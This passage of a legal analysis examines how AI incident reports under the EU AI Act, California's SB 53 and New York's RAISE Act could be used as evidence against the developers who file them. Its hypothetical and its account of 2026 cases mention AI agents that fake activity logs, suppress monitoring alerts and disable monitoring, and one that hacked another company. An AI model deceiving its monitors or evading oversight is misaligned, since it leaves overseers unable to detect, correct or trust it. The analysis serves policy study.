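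National protection would also have gaps. If one of the three countries in the recruitment case adopted use immunity, the other two could still rely on the reports they received. National immunity would not bind the AI Office either, so it would not protect a frontier developer whose system runs on its own model.

National law can also increase exposure. The omnibus acknowledges that member states may set penalties "of a criminal nature" for practices the Act bans, and their power to set penalties also covers every other infringement. If a country set criminal penalties for failing to report incidents, a self-employed provider would have a stronger claim to the right to silence recognised in *DB v Consob*.

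Each member state also decides how far its authorities can fine public bodies. A public employment agency that developed its own recruitment system might therefore be able to report a skipped bias check without risking a fine, while a private company that reported the same lapse could be fined up to 3% of its turnover.

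## California: from the Office of Emergency Services to the Attorney General

Under California's SB 53, frontier developers report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services (OES), and only the Attorney General can sue them for a penalty. Reports may therefore take longer to reach the Attorney General, but SB 53 does not stop OES from passing them on or the Attorney General from using them.

### How a report can reach the Attorney General

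Developers and members of the public can submit incident reports confidentially through OES's secure online portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. OES must review reports from developers and may review those from the public. A company harmed by a model could therefore file its own account, and OES could compare it with the developer's.

The portal belongs to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, a unit of OES. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), a briefing for senators on the final bill, describes the center as the hub of the state government's cybersecurity work and says it coordinates information sharing. State law gives the Attorney General's office a representative there. That representative may not see AI incident reports, but the Legislature created the center to share information between agencies.

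Section 22757.13(e) of SB 53 lets OES or the Attorney General transmit incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". The clause does not name the Attorney General as a recipient, but the Attorney General heads the state's Department of Justice, an obvious choice of agency when a report shows a violation that only the Attorney General can pursue. The clause also lets the Attorney General transmit reports, which implies that the office may have them.

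OES decides whether to transmit a report. It must "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security and the developer's cybersecurity. The list does not include the risk that the recipient will penalize the developer. OES does not have to tell the developer that it has transmitted the report, so the developer may first learn of it when the Attorney General demands its testing records.

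SB 53 treats other safety disclosures differently:

| Document | Who receives it first | Does SB 53 expressly allow officials to pass it on? | Does SB 53 exempt it from public-records law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report | OES | Yes | Yes |
| Summary of catastrophic risk from internal use | OES | No, and OES must limit access to staff who need to know | Yes |
| Employee's protected disclosure to the state | Attorney General | Yes | Yes |
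| Warning of imminent death or serious injury | An appropriate authority, such as the police | Not addressed | No, unless the developer also files it with OES |

The internal-use summaries, which can be more damaging than an incident report, have the strongest protection. But that protection helps the developer very little, because the Attorney General can demand the developer's own copy of a summary.

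An urgent warning has the least protection because it may go directly to a police department, which could start a criminal investigation without hearing from OES.

The separation between OES and the Attorney General gives developers some practical protection. The official who first reads a report works on emergencies and has no duty to refer violations. OES cannot impose fines, and if it is busy or sees no continuing danger, it may review the report and do nothing more. A developer that reports to the European AI Office lacks this protection, because the office that receives the report can also build a case against it.

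But the Attorney General can also ask OES for reports, and has good reason to, because failing to report is itself a violation and the Attorney General cannot easily tell whether a developer has reported an incident without knowing what OES received. The Attorney General can probably use a report as evidence in court, since California's evidence rules generally allow a party's own statements to be used against it. The public-records exemption does not prevent this.

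### The four grounds for a penalty

Section 22757.15 lists four grounds on which a large frontier developer may have to pay up to $1 million per violation. A truthful incident report could help prove any of them.

| Ground | What a truthful report might reveal | Does the good-faith exception apply? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer did not publish or transmit a required document, or the document did not comply with the law | The developer assessed the risks of using the model internally but never sent OES a summary | No |
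| The developer made a materially false or misleading statement | No outside expert tested the model, although the developer had announced that one did | Yes |
| The developer did not report an incident as required | Engineers found the false logs two months before the company filed | No |
| The developer did not comply with its own frontier AI framework | The developer skipped a test that its framework promised | No |

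The last ground creates the most exposure because frameworks cover much the same subjects as incidents. The California Legislature requires each framework to describe how the developer tests for dangerous capabilities, uses outside assessors, secures its model weights, responds to critical safety incidents, and manages the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight. If a model sends false logs to its developer's monitoring software, the Attorney General could question whether the developer followed several of these parts of its framework. The framework is public, so the Attorney General already knows what the developer promised and needs only the facts about whether it kept those promises.

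The penalty section does not require intent or negligence. A developer that skipped the test has broken its framework, whether someone misread a calendar or wanted to meet a launch date. The reason could affect the size of the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation. SB 53 does not list self-reporting or cooperation as a reason to reduce it. A court might accept that a prompt report made the violation less severe, and the Attorney General might settle for less or decide not to sue, but neither is required to do so.

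How much an incident report can prove also depends on how the developer worded its framework. A single missing test would break the promise that "an outside expert will test every model before our staff use it widely," while "we consider outside testing where appropriate" is much harder to break. SB 53 requires a framework to address outside testing but sets no minimum standard, so a developer worried about future incident reports has a reason to promise less. It can also weaken an existing promise if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days, although this would not excuse a test it had already skipped.

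Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty section does not apply to them. If a startup with $200 million in revenue failed to report that it had lost control of its model and someone had been injured, it would violate SB 53 but face no penalty under it. An honest report also could not show that the startup broke its framework, because SB 53 does not require it to have one.

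The Attorney General might still sue the startup under California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows claims against businesses for unlawful practices, including breaches of other statutes. The startup could reply that the Legislature chose not to penalize smaller companies. The Attorney General could answer that this choice applies only to the penalties in SB 53.

### The good-faith exception

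The words "good faith" in SB 53 could mislead a developer deciding whether to report. The good-faith exception excuses a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or compliance with a framework if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. The exception does not cover the other three grounds for a penalty.

Suppose a manager tells a company's communications staff that an outside expert has tested the model, and shows them a signed contract for the work. The staff publish a statement saying so. The expert never started, and the company discovers this only after the model sends false logs. The company would probably owe no penalty for the statement, because its staff had good reason to believe it, but it could still owe one for not having the test done.

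The exception covers only penalties for false statements, so it does not help a developer that reports the missing test truthfully and in good faith. That developer has supplied the evidence against itself and is otherwise in the same legal position as one whose missing test the Attorney General discovers independently.

### Employees who disclose a violation

SB 53 prohibits a frontier developer from retaliating against a "covered employee" for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information shows such a violation or danger, but is protected even if the belief turns out to be wrong.

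If the developer fires the employee, the law makes the decision hard to defend. The employee must show that the disclosure was more likely than not a contributing factor in the firing. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. An employee who wins can also recover attorney's fees.

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. A safety engineer who planned the skipped test would probably qualify, while an accountant who noticed that the company never paid the tester might not. The accountant could instead rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves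 in force.

These rules increase the company's exposure in two ways. First, an employee can go directly to the Attorney General, so the separation between OES and the enforcer doesn't protect the company. Second, if the engineer has already described the missing test, the Attorney General can see what the company's short incident report left out.

Second, large developers must run an anonymous internal channel for the same kinds of concerns. They must send the employee who raised a concern monthly updates on the investigation and share the disclosures and responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If the engineer used this channel in January and the company reported the incident in May, the records could show that its leaders knew about the false logs before the company filed its report. The company may withhold a disclosure from an officer or director whom the employee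 has accused, but the disclosure remains in its files.

SB 53 lets an employee who reveals the missing test sue if the company retaliates, but it does not protect the company if the Attorney General uses the company's own report to seek a penalty.

### Whether a court could imply immunity

A developer could ask a court to read into SB 53 a limit on how its reports can later be used against it. California's highest court did something similar for drivers in *Byers*, a hit-and-run case. The developer could point out that the Legislature told courts to construe SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes, which include timely reporting, and argue that companies will disclose more if their reports cannot be used to punish them.

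This argument would probably fail. *Byers* concerned a privilege that companies do not have, and the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the California court's limit. The Legislature also wrote the protections it wanted into SB 53. It exempted reports from public-records law, excused false statements that were reasonable, and protected employees from retaliation. It could also have restricted how the reports may be used, as California already does for certain accident reports that drivers must file.

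Section 5(c) of SB 53 is a further obstacle to implied immunity. It provides that the law's duties are cumulative with duties under other laws and "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". If a report revealed that a developer had deceived its customers, the Attorney General could therefore argue that the immunity would take away an existing remedy under consumer law.

Section 5(c) applies less directly to SB 53's own penalties, because those did not exist before SB 53. A developer could therefore ask for immunity only from penalties under section 22757.15. To grant it, a court would have to hold that the same report could be used to prove a violation of the Unfair Competition Law but not of SB 53, and nothing in the text supports that distinction.

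OES could not easily provide the protection itself, because SB 53 authorizes it to adopt regulations about equivalent federal reporting rules, not about the use of reports in penalty cases. It could choose to transmit reports only when public safety requires it, but this would not bind the Attorney General. The Attorney General could publish a leniency policy for developers that report their own violations, as prosecutors do in other fields, but does not appear to have done so by early December 2026.

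### Why reports go to the Office of Emergency Services

The Legislature first planned to send incident reports directly to the Attorney General, who enforces the law. An earlier California Assembly committee analysis describes a reporting system that the Attorney General would administer. Amendments on September 5, 2025, made OES the recipient instead, a little over three weeks before the Governor signed the bill.

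The final Senate analysis still partly reflects the earlier plan. In it, the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, and some of the bill's sponsors refer to reports to the Attorney General. The cost estimate assumes that the same eight Department of Justice staff would review incident reports, investigate violations and enforce the law, at about $2 million a year. The Attorney General's power to transmit incident reports may also be left over from that plan.

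The analysis does not give protecting developers from their own reports as a reason for the change. It contains no proposal, from supporters or opponents, for use immunity or any other limit on later use of the reports. The trade group Chamber of Progress warned that vague definitions could "unfairly penalize developers who are acting responsibly" and expose companies to investigation over hypothetical risks. It wanted clearer definitions and lighter duties, and objected that publishing safety documents could reveal business secrets. None of its arguments in the analysis concerned the use of an incident report as evidence.

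Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to report safety incidents directly to the enforcer, the Attorney General, within 72 hours. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and convened a group of experts, which published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The Senate analysis quotes two of the report's recommendations on disclosure. They were to combine mandatory reports from developers with voluntary reports from users, and to consider broader protection for whistleblowers, drawing on ideas of "good faith" reporting in fields such as cybersecurity.

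The experts also recommended a safe harbor, meaning protection from legal consequences for people who meet certain conditions. The Verge's *California is trying to regulate its AI giants — again* describes it as a safe harbor for researchers who conduct third-party evaluations. It could therefore have protected an outside expert who found a dangerous flaw, but not a developer that reported its own missing test. *California’s New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*, a summary by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, could be read as extending the protection to developers that disclose known risks, because it mentions the safe harbor right after the recommendation that developers face liability for hiding them. SB 53 did not include a safe harbor for researchers or developers.

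After the law took effect, Arnold and Llerena (2026) made a proposal that addressed the problem more directly. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, they observed that companies that volunteer information will face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones, and suggested letting companies anonymize and aggregate their reports so that governments could learn from problems without punishing the companies that found them. This would protect a developer better than use immunity in one respect, because an investigator would not know whose records to demand. It would work poorly in an emergency, when officials need to know which model is causing the danger. California has not adopted the idea.

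Most of the pressure in 2026 has been for more reporting. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a guide to implementing the law, says California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. If the Legislature requires more detailed reports without limiting their use, developers' exposure will grow.

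### Reporting and allegations in 2026

No incident report filed under SB 53 appears to have become public by early December 2026. Developers may still have filed reports, which the records exemption would keep secret. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told a hearing on August 10 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

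OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face, the best-known incident of the year, apparently did not have to be reported. At the same hearing, OES official Jonathan Snow said that it "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. Snow spoke before the research groups METR and Redwood Research published their investigation in late August. METR found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. That finding makes the deception clause more relevant, but the hack would still have to meet the clause's other conditions.

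#### The Midas Project's complaints

The first public allegations under SB 53 were about a company's compliance with its own safety framework, not a failure to report an incident. In February, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating its framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that this rating required safeguards against a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

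OpenAI denied the violation, saying that it needed the safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The company called the framework's wording ambiguous and said that its tests had not shown such autonomy, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

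The dispute shows that in a framework case the state would have to prove both what the developer did and what it had promised. Both sides largely agreed about what OpenAI had done but disagreed about what it had promised. An incident report is good evidence of a developer's conduct, but it cannot establish what an unclear promise meant. In the skipped-test case, the promise is specific, so the same admission would be much more damaging to the developer.

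The Midas Project made a second complaint in September. In its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, OpenAI had promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the company had since released GPT-5.6 Preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with SB 53. It had assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework, but according to the Midas Project, that framework does not include an assessment of loss of control.

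If the allegation is correct, it could support two of the four grounds for a penalty. OpenAI would have broken its framework by not assigning the tiers, and its published reports on the models might not comply with SB 53, which requires summaries of the risk assessments that a framework calls for. The Midas Project could make both complaints from OpenAI's own publications, without confidential information. Unlike the public, the Attorney General can also use incident reports in this way.

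#### The lawsuit over the Hugging Face hack

In September, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation of the Hugging Face hack. He served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, according to Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*, and sued the company on November 16. *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reported that the state wants civil penalties and a court order forcing OpenAI to change its practices.

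The cover page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and a public-nuisance statute, not SB 53. The case illustrates why section 5(c) matters, because even if SB 53 had barred using incident reports to prove violations of SB 53 itself, the state could have sued under these older laws.

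The complaint also shows how the Attorney General can use a company's own account against it. OpenAI had said that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Bonta argues that this reveals "alarming gaps" in the company's security and monitoring. He also cited OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI volunteered this information, but a mandatory report containing the same facts would have been just as useful to the state.

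Officials in other states had already used OpenAI's statements to identify records it should keep. On August 3, less than two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 counterparts, none from California, told the company to preserve 11 categories of material. They defined several categories by quoting the announcement. One category covered every case in which a model had used publicly exposed credentials to enter other services.

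These cases do not show that OpenAI would have been safer staying silent. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack five days before OpenAI did and had reported it to the FBI, so investigators might have traced it to OpenAI anyway. Bonta also criticized the company for failing to provide detailed information about dozens of other incidents. *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that he called the hack one of "80 known incidents". OpenAI responded that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab faces, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since the hack.

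#### The first annual summary

Starting January 1, 2027, OES will summarize incidents annually, and the Attorney General will do the same for employees' disclosures. OES's first summary may show for the first time whether developers have filed any reports. If it covers only one or two incidents, removing the names may not hide who was involved, because few companies train frontier models and many of their incidents have already been in the news. Someone outside the government could then compare the summary with the developers' published frameworks, as the Midas Project did with OpenAI's model releases.

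## New York: a regulator told to consider informing the prosecutor

New York's RAISE Act follows California's SB 53 closely, but it requires the office that receives an incident report to consider sending it to the Attorney General. Under SB 53, OES is free to keep the report to itself.

### The two versions of the law

The Legislature passed the first version in June 2025. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) would have required developers to disclose each safety incident directly to the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division. As the enforcer, the Attorney General would have received every report without relying on another agency.

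Under the first version, a report might also have helped show that the release itself was illegal, because that version banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. It also banned knowing, materially misleading omissions in the documents it required, so a developer that reported the false logs but deliberately left out the skipped test might have broken that rule. The current laws in both states forbid false or misleading statements but do not mention omissions.

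Governor Kathy Hochul opened negotiations with a proposal nearly identical to SB 53, according to City & State (2025), and legislators agreed to rewrite the bill on that basis with a few stronger provisions. She signed the original bill in December 2025 and the amendments on March 27, 2026. Under the amended law, reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which regulates banks and insurers. The office is now called DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust).

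| | Original RAISE bill | Amended RAISE Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First recipient of an incident report | Attorney General and homeland security division | DIGIT | OES |
| How the Attorney General gets it | From the developer | DIGIT must consider sending it | OES may send it |
| Risks to trade secrets and security | No rule on sharing | DIGIT may consider them | OES must strongly consider them |
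| Public-records exemption for reports | None in the bill | Yes | Yes |

### What DIGIT must consider

Section 1422(5) of the amended Act lets DIGIT send reports to other government bodies. DIGIT "shall consider" sending them to the Attorney General "as appropriate", but it may decide not to. The factors it can weigh include the severity of the incident, continuing risks and "legal or regulatory obligations". The last phrase could refer to obligations the developer has broken, which would be a reason to tell the Attorney General, or to DIGIT's own obligations to share information.

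Exposure is narrower than under the original bill, because a report may now stay with DIGIT, but wider than in California. An OES official can treat the false logs as an emergency without considering penalties, while a DIGIT official must consider, for each report, whether to inform the Attorney General. If the report mentions the skipped test, the DIGIT official would find it hard to justify not passing it on.

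The clause also covers the quarterly summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, which SB 53 does not expressly allow OES to share. Suppose the developer's incident report omits the skipped test, but its latest summary described the test as complete. DIGIT could give both documents to New York's Attorney General, who could then ask for the test results.

Developers have less ground to object to report sharing in New York than in California. Under section 1422, as codified in the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), DIGIT "may consider, at its discretion" the risks to trade secrets and security that California's OES must strongly consider. The difference matters more for business secrets than for penalties, because neither state lists the risk of a penalty as a reason to withhold a report.

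The Attorney General has sources of information other than DIGIT. On November 17, 2026, Letitia James announced a unit to lead enforcement of the RAISE Act. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) reports that the unit will also supply technical expertise to other investigators in her office. Two months earlier, James had urged AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through a whistleblower portal that accepts anonymous complaints, according to the local news report *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026).

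The RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections. An early amendment removed them. The bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, said this was because New York labor law already covered most of the same conduct, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The Act also lacks SB 53's requirement for an internal reporting channel. But a large developer covered by both laws will keep records from that channel anyway, and New York's Attorney General could demand them.

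### How the department treats companies that report breaches

DIGIT has no record yet, but its parent department, DFS, has a long one. In Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, Michael Borgia, a partner at Davis Wright Tremaine, calls DFS "one of the most ambitious and aggressive technology regulators in the country". Vivek Mohan, a partner at Gibson Dunn, expects it to bring a bank regulator's "supervisory mindset" to AI.

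The department's cybersecurity regulation, in force since 2017, is the closest precedent because it also has a 72-hour reporting deadline. Banks, insurers and other licensed companies must notify DFS of certain cyber incidents. They must also certify each year that they comply with the regulation's security rules or, since 2023, acknowledge that they do not. When a company reports a breach, the department can therefore check whether the required safeguards were in place and whether the company's certifications were true.

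EyeMed, a vision-insurance company, reported a 2020 phishing attack in which an intruder got into a shared email account. DFS found that EyeMed had not fully introduced multifactor authentication, had let nine employees share the account's login and had not done an adequate risk assessment. DFS concluded that the company's certifications were wrong, and in 2022 EyeMed agreed to pay $4.5 million. It had already agreed to pay the Attorney General $600,000 over the same breach.

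DFS has also penalized companies that did not report breaches. In a routine examination, it discovered that Residential Mortgage Services, a lender, had not reported a 2019 breach, and the lender agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty in 2021. The RAISE Act gives DIGIT no express power to conduct such examinations, so DIGIT will rely more on what developers and employees tell it.

The department also learns from reports. In February 2021, after two auto insurers reported that thieves were taking driver's license numbers from online quote tools, it warned the whole industry. Three years later, the department and the Attorney General jointly announced $11.3 million in penalties against GEICO and Travelers over thefts from their quoting systems.

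Cooperation can reduce a penalty under the cybersecurity regulation, but it does not provide immunity. The regulation lists cooperation and good faith among the factors the department considers, and the department's settlements commonly credit companies for helping investigators. The list does not apply to the Attorney General's penalties under the RAISE Act.

The precedent is imperfect because DFS could itself penalize EyeMed, while only the Attorney General can seek penalties over AI incidents. The department's practices will mainly affect how often DIGIT passes reports to the Attorney General. The EyeMed and GEICO cases suggest the two offices are willing to pursue the same breach.

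### Fines from DIGIT and higher penalties for later violations

Unlike OES, DIGIT can impose some fines. Section 1428 requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement giving their owners, addresses and contacts, and anything else DIGIT asks for. After notice and a hearing, DIGIT can charge $1,000 for each day that a statement is missing or false information goes uncorrected. An incident report is unlikely to contradict a list of owners, but if DIGIT began asking which outside experts test a developer's models, a report on the skipped test could show that the developer had answered falsely.

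The Attorney General's penalties are much larger, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each "subsequent violation", a term the Act does not define. Suppose a report helps prove that the developer skipped the test, published a false statement that the test took place, and filed late. If every violation after the first is subsequent, the maximum for the three is $7 million. If the higher figure applies only after an earlier penalty, the maximum is $3 million, at $1 million each, the same as in California.

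Only the state can collect these penalties, because section 1427(2) rules out private lawsuits for violations of the Act.

### Arguing that someone else was responsible

Section 1427(3), which has no counterpart in SB 53, preserves a large frontier developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for harm from an incident. If a patient dies in the skipped-test case, the developer could report that its model's false logs led to a faulty update and still argue that the hospital's software company should have caught the fault before installing the update.

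The clause works somewhat like a no-admission statement, since a developer that reports a death can still argue that someone else caused it. But the clause does not create a defense, and the developer could probably have made the same argument without it. The Attorney General may still use every fact in the report.

It also deals with responsibility for harm, but none of the grounds for a penalty requires harm. If the Attorney General seeks a penalty for breaking a promise to test the model, the software company's carelessness is not a defense, though it might make the violation seem less severe. Blaming the software company also gives that company a reason to ask publicly what testing the developer did.

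The original bill protected developers more strongly. Harm inflicted by another person did not count as the developer's unless three conditions held:

- the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm;
- the other person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities;
- the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

This test could have exempted some harms from the reporting duty. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that the final law dropped it. A developer whose model materially contributed to a catastrophe must now report it before any dispute over responsibility is resolved.

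### The governor's signing memo

Hochul's memo on the original bill addressed the related problem of what a developer may not know about an incident. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reproduces her description of the agreement with legislators, under which the developer's report "may describe limitations on the frontier developer's knowledge" of the incident when an unaffiliated third party has modified the model. This would suit a developer that lets anyone download its model, since it may not know what changed if a stranger retrains the model and uses it in an attack.

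In *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, Berman and Oberfield (2025) read the memo as letting developers qualify their liability by separating what they controlled from what third parties did. The quoted passage supports a narrower reading, because it concerns what the developer knew. A developer that writes "we do not know how the attacker changed the model" explains a gap in its report but does not excuse skipping a test before release.

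The memo's legal weight is also doubtful because the March amendments do not include this passage. A developer could cite the passage as evidence of the agreement behind the law, and the Attorney General could reply that the Legislature chose not to enact it. The omission makes little practical difference to developers, since the Act does not stop them from stating what they do not know.

An incident can be hard to diagnose within 72 hours even if nobody has modified the model. Burgher Gray's *New York's RAISE Act: A Critical Assessment* (2026), a law firm's analysis written before the amendments were final, argued that the memo did not solve this problem and found no safe harbor for good-faith early reports that developers later correct. The amended Act's good-faith exception and its provision for amended reports partly address the problem, but the Attorney General can still compare the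 first report with the corrected one.

### Whether DIGIT could limit the use of reports

Section 1429 lets DIGIT adopt rules to implement the Act "as needed". OES lacks this power, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* points out. DIGIT could use it to give developers modest protection. It could publish criteria that limit referrals to the Attorney General to severe incidents or signs of concealment. It could also state on its form that a report is not an admission, or promise not to use incident reports when it imposes its own daily fines.

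The regulator probably could not create use immunity against the Attorney General by rule, because the Act itself gives the Attorney General the power to seek penalties. New York courts also limit how far agencies can make policy through rules. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the state's highest court struck down a health agency's indoor smoking restrictions because the agency had made policy choices that belonged to the Legislature. Deciding how much enforcement to give up in return for franker reports looks like such a choice.

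The examples in section 1429 would all add to what developers must disclose. DIGIT may consider requiring post-incident information, plans for sharing information, and copies of developers' frameworks. If it required a root cause analysis, a large developer that did not file a compliant one could commit a separate violation, because the Attorney General can seek a penalty when a large developer does not transmit a document required under the Act.

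Such a rule could also weaken confidentiality, because the public-records exemption covers incident reports submitted under section 1422 and might not cover a later analysis required under section 1429. DIGIT could reduce this risk by making the analysis part of the section 1422 report. Otherwise, the developer might have to rely on New York's general exemptions, such as the one for trade secrets.

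DIGIT appears not to have proposed any rules on incident reports by late November 2026. Its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, was previously head of compliance at an AI security company (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). DIGIT opened its registration portal on November 10, and large developers must register by January 1, 2027 (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Any rules must go through public notice and comment, according to the law firm Davis Polk, so developers could ask for limits on referrals before DIGIT requires more detail.

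Another bill could expand the record without rules from DIGIT. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposal for independent audits by state-licensed auditors and closer scrutiny of how companies develop models. An auditor might discover the skipped test before the model sent any false logs, and the developer's later incident report would confirm a violation already on file.

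## How reports reach other governments, courts and private claimants

A serious incident can require several reports. Suppose the developer that skipped the outside test learns on March 10, 2027, that its model's false logs let a faulty update reach a hospital, where a patient died. The developer must report to New York by March 13, to the European AI Office by March 20 and to California by March 25. It may also have to tell the police, its customers and its investors, and anyone who obtains two of these accounts can compare them.

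### When reports disagree

Most differences between reports will be innocent. On March 13, the engineers may believe that the company's monitoring worked, and by March 20 they may have learned that it accepted false logs. A prosecutor could still argue that the company knew the truth on March 13 and hid it. That would make the New York report a false statement, which carries its own penalty. The good-faith exception would be easier to invoke if the first report listed what the engineers had not yet checked.

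The forms also require different levels of detail. The European code requires the chain of events that led to the death, while the two states require only a short statement. If the developer mentions the missing test only in Europe, it has followed both sets of instructions, but an American prosecutor who obtains the European version may call the shorter one evasive. The developer could avoid this by sending the detailed chronology everywhere, but that would reveal the violation to two states whose forms do not require that information.

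The date of a report can also be used against a developer. If a developer reports an incident to New York on March 13 and to California on March 30, the New York report is evidence that it had discovered the incident by March 13 and therefore missed California's 15-day deadline.

Failing to report to one state can also create evidence against a developer. California and New York define a critical safety incident in the same words, so a developer that reports an incident to New York but not to California has supplied evidence that it broke California law. Reporting only to California is easier to explain, because New York's RAISE Act covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York.

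### Which governments may share reports

All three jurisdictions expressly allow some sharing with other governments.

| Sender | Permitted recipients outside its own government | Recipients that may need another legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| California's OES or Attorney General | The federal government | Other states and foreign governments |
| New York's DIGIT | "Other governmental entities" | Perhaps foreign governments, which the law does not name |
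| European Commission and member states, under Article 78 of the AI Act | Regulators outside the EU that have a confidentiality arrangement with them, where sharing is necessary | Regulators without such an arrangement |

California may also send reports to "appropriate state agencies", which most naturally means California's own agencies. A court could read the list of permitted recipients as complete, and OES would then need the developer's consent or other legal authority to send a report to New York. New York's broader wording would let DIGIT send its copy to California.

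Sharing a report with another government can weaken its confidentiality. New York's public-records law exempts the reports DIGIT shares, but New York cannot exempt them from California's public-records law or the federal Freedom of Information Act. SB 53 exempts reports submitted to OES, so a New York report sent directly to California's Attorney General might be protected only by a more general exemption, such as the one for investigative files.

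An enforcer can demand a developer's own copies of everything the developer filed elsewhere, so the enforcer may not need another government's help. Private parties can also move evidence across borders. In *Intel v. Advanced Micro Devices* (2004), the U.S. Supreme Court held that American courts may order a company to produce documents for a European Commission competition case when the rival that filed the complaint requests them. Courts may refuse such requests, and on remand the trial court refused AMD's.

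### Replacing state reports with a federal one

California and New York would both let a developer follow a federal reporting rule in place of their own. OES in California or DIGIT in New York must first adopt a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose requirements are substantially equivalent or stricter. The developer then declares that it will follow the federal rule. If it breaks that rule, it also violates the state law.

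California would not require a copy of the federal report, so OES might never see it. New York requires developers to send DIGIT a copy when they file with federal authorities, and DIGIT could pass it to the Attorney General.

Congress has not passed a law limiting how AI incident reports can later be used, but a pending bill would do so. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House in June, would require reports to the Department of Commerce within seven days. It would bar the use of these reports as evidence against the developer, in wording close to that of a 2022 federal law on cyber incidents. It would also forbid federal, state and local governments from using the information to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action against it.

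Officials could still use a report to respond to a danger or to enforce the bill's own reporting rules. They could also penalize the underlying violation if they proved it with information "obtained independently of the report", a limit that comes close to derivative-use immunity.

A bar on use would not by itself prevent a state from designating the rule, because the equivalence test covers reporting requirements, not what officials do with reports. The seven-day deadline might be too long for New York, which allows 72 hours, but it is stricter than California's. Designation is optional, so either office could refuse to designate a rule that weakened enforcement.

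The developer's protection would depend heavily on that choice. Moran's bill does not displace state reporting laws, and it protects only what a developer submits to the Department of Commerce. If California designated the federal rule, the developer would file only the protected report. Otherwise, it would also have to file a report with OES, which the Attorney General could treat as an independent source.

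It is less clear whether the federal protection covers the copy a developer submits to New York. The developer would argue that the copy contains the same protected information as the original report. The state could answer that the developer submitted the copy under New York law. The developer probably has the better argument, because the bill expressly forbids states to use the information and because New York could otherwise defeat the federal protection by asking for a copy.

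The bill would leave other gaps. It could not bind the AI Office, and an American prosecutor who obtained the developer's European report might argue that the report is an independent source. The bill also protects preparatory material only if the developer created it for the "sole purpose" of the report. Engineers usually investigate an incident partly to fix the model, and the bill would therefore leave much of their analysis unprotected.

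### Federal bills and preemption

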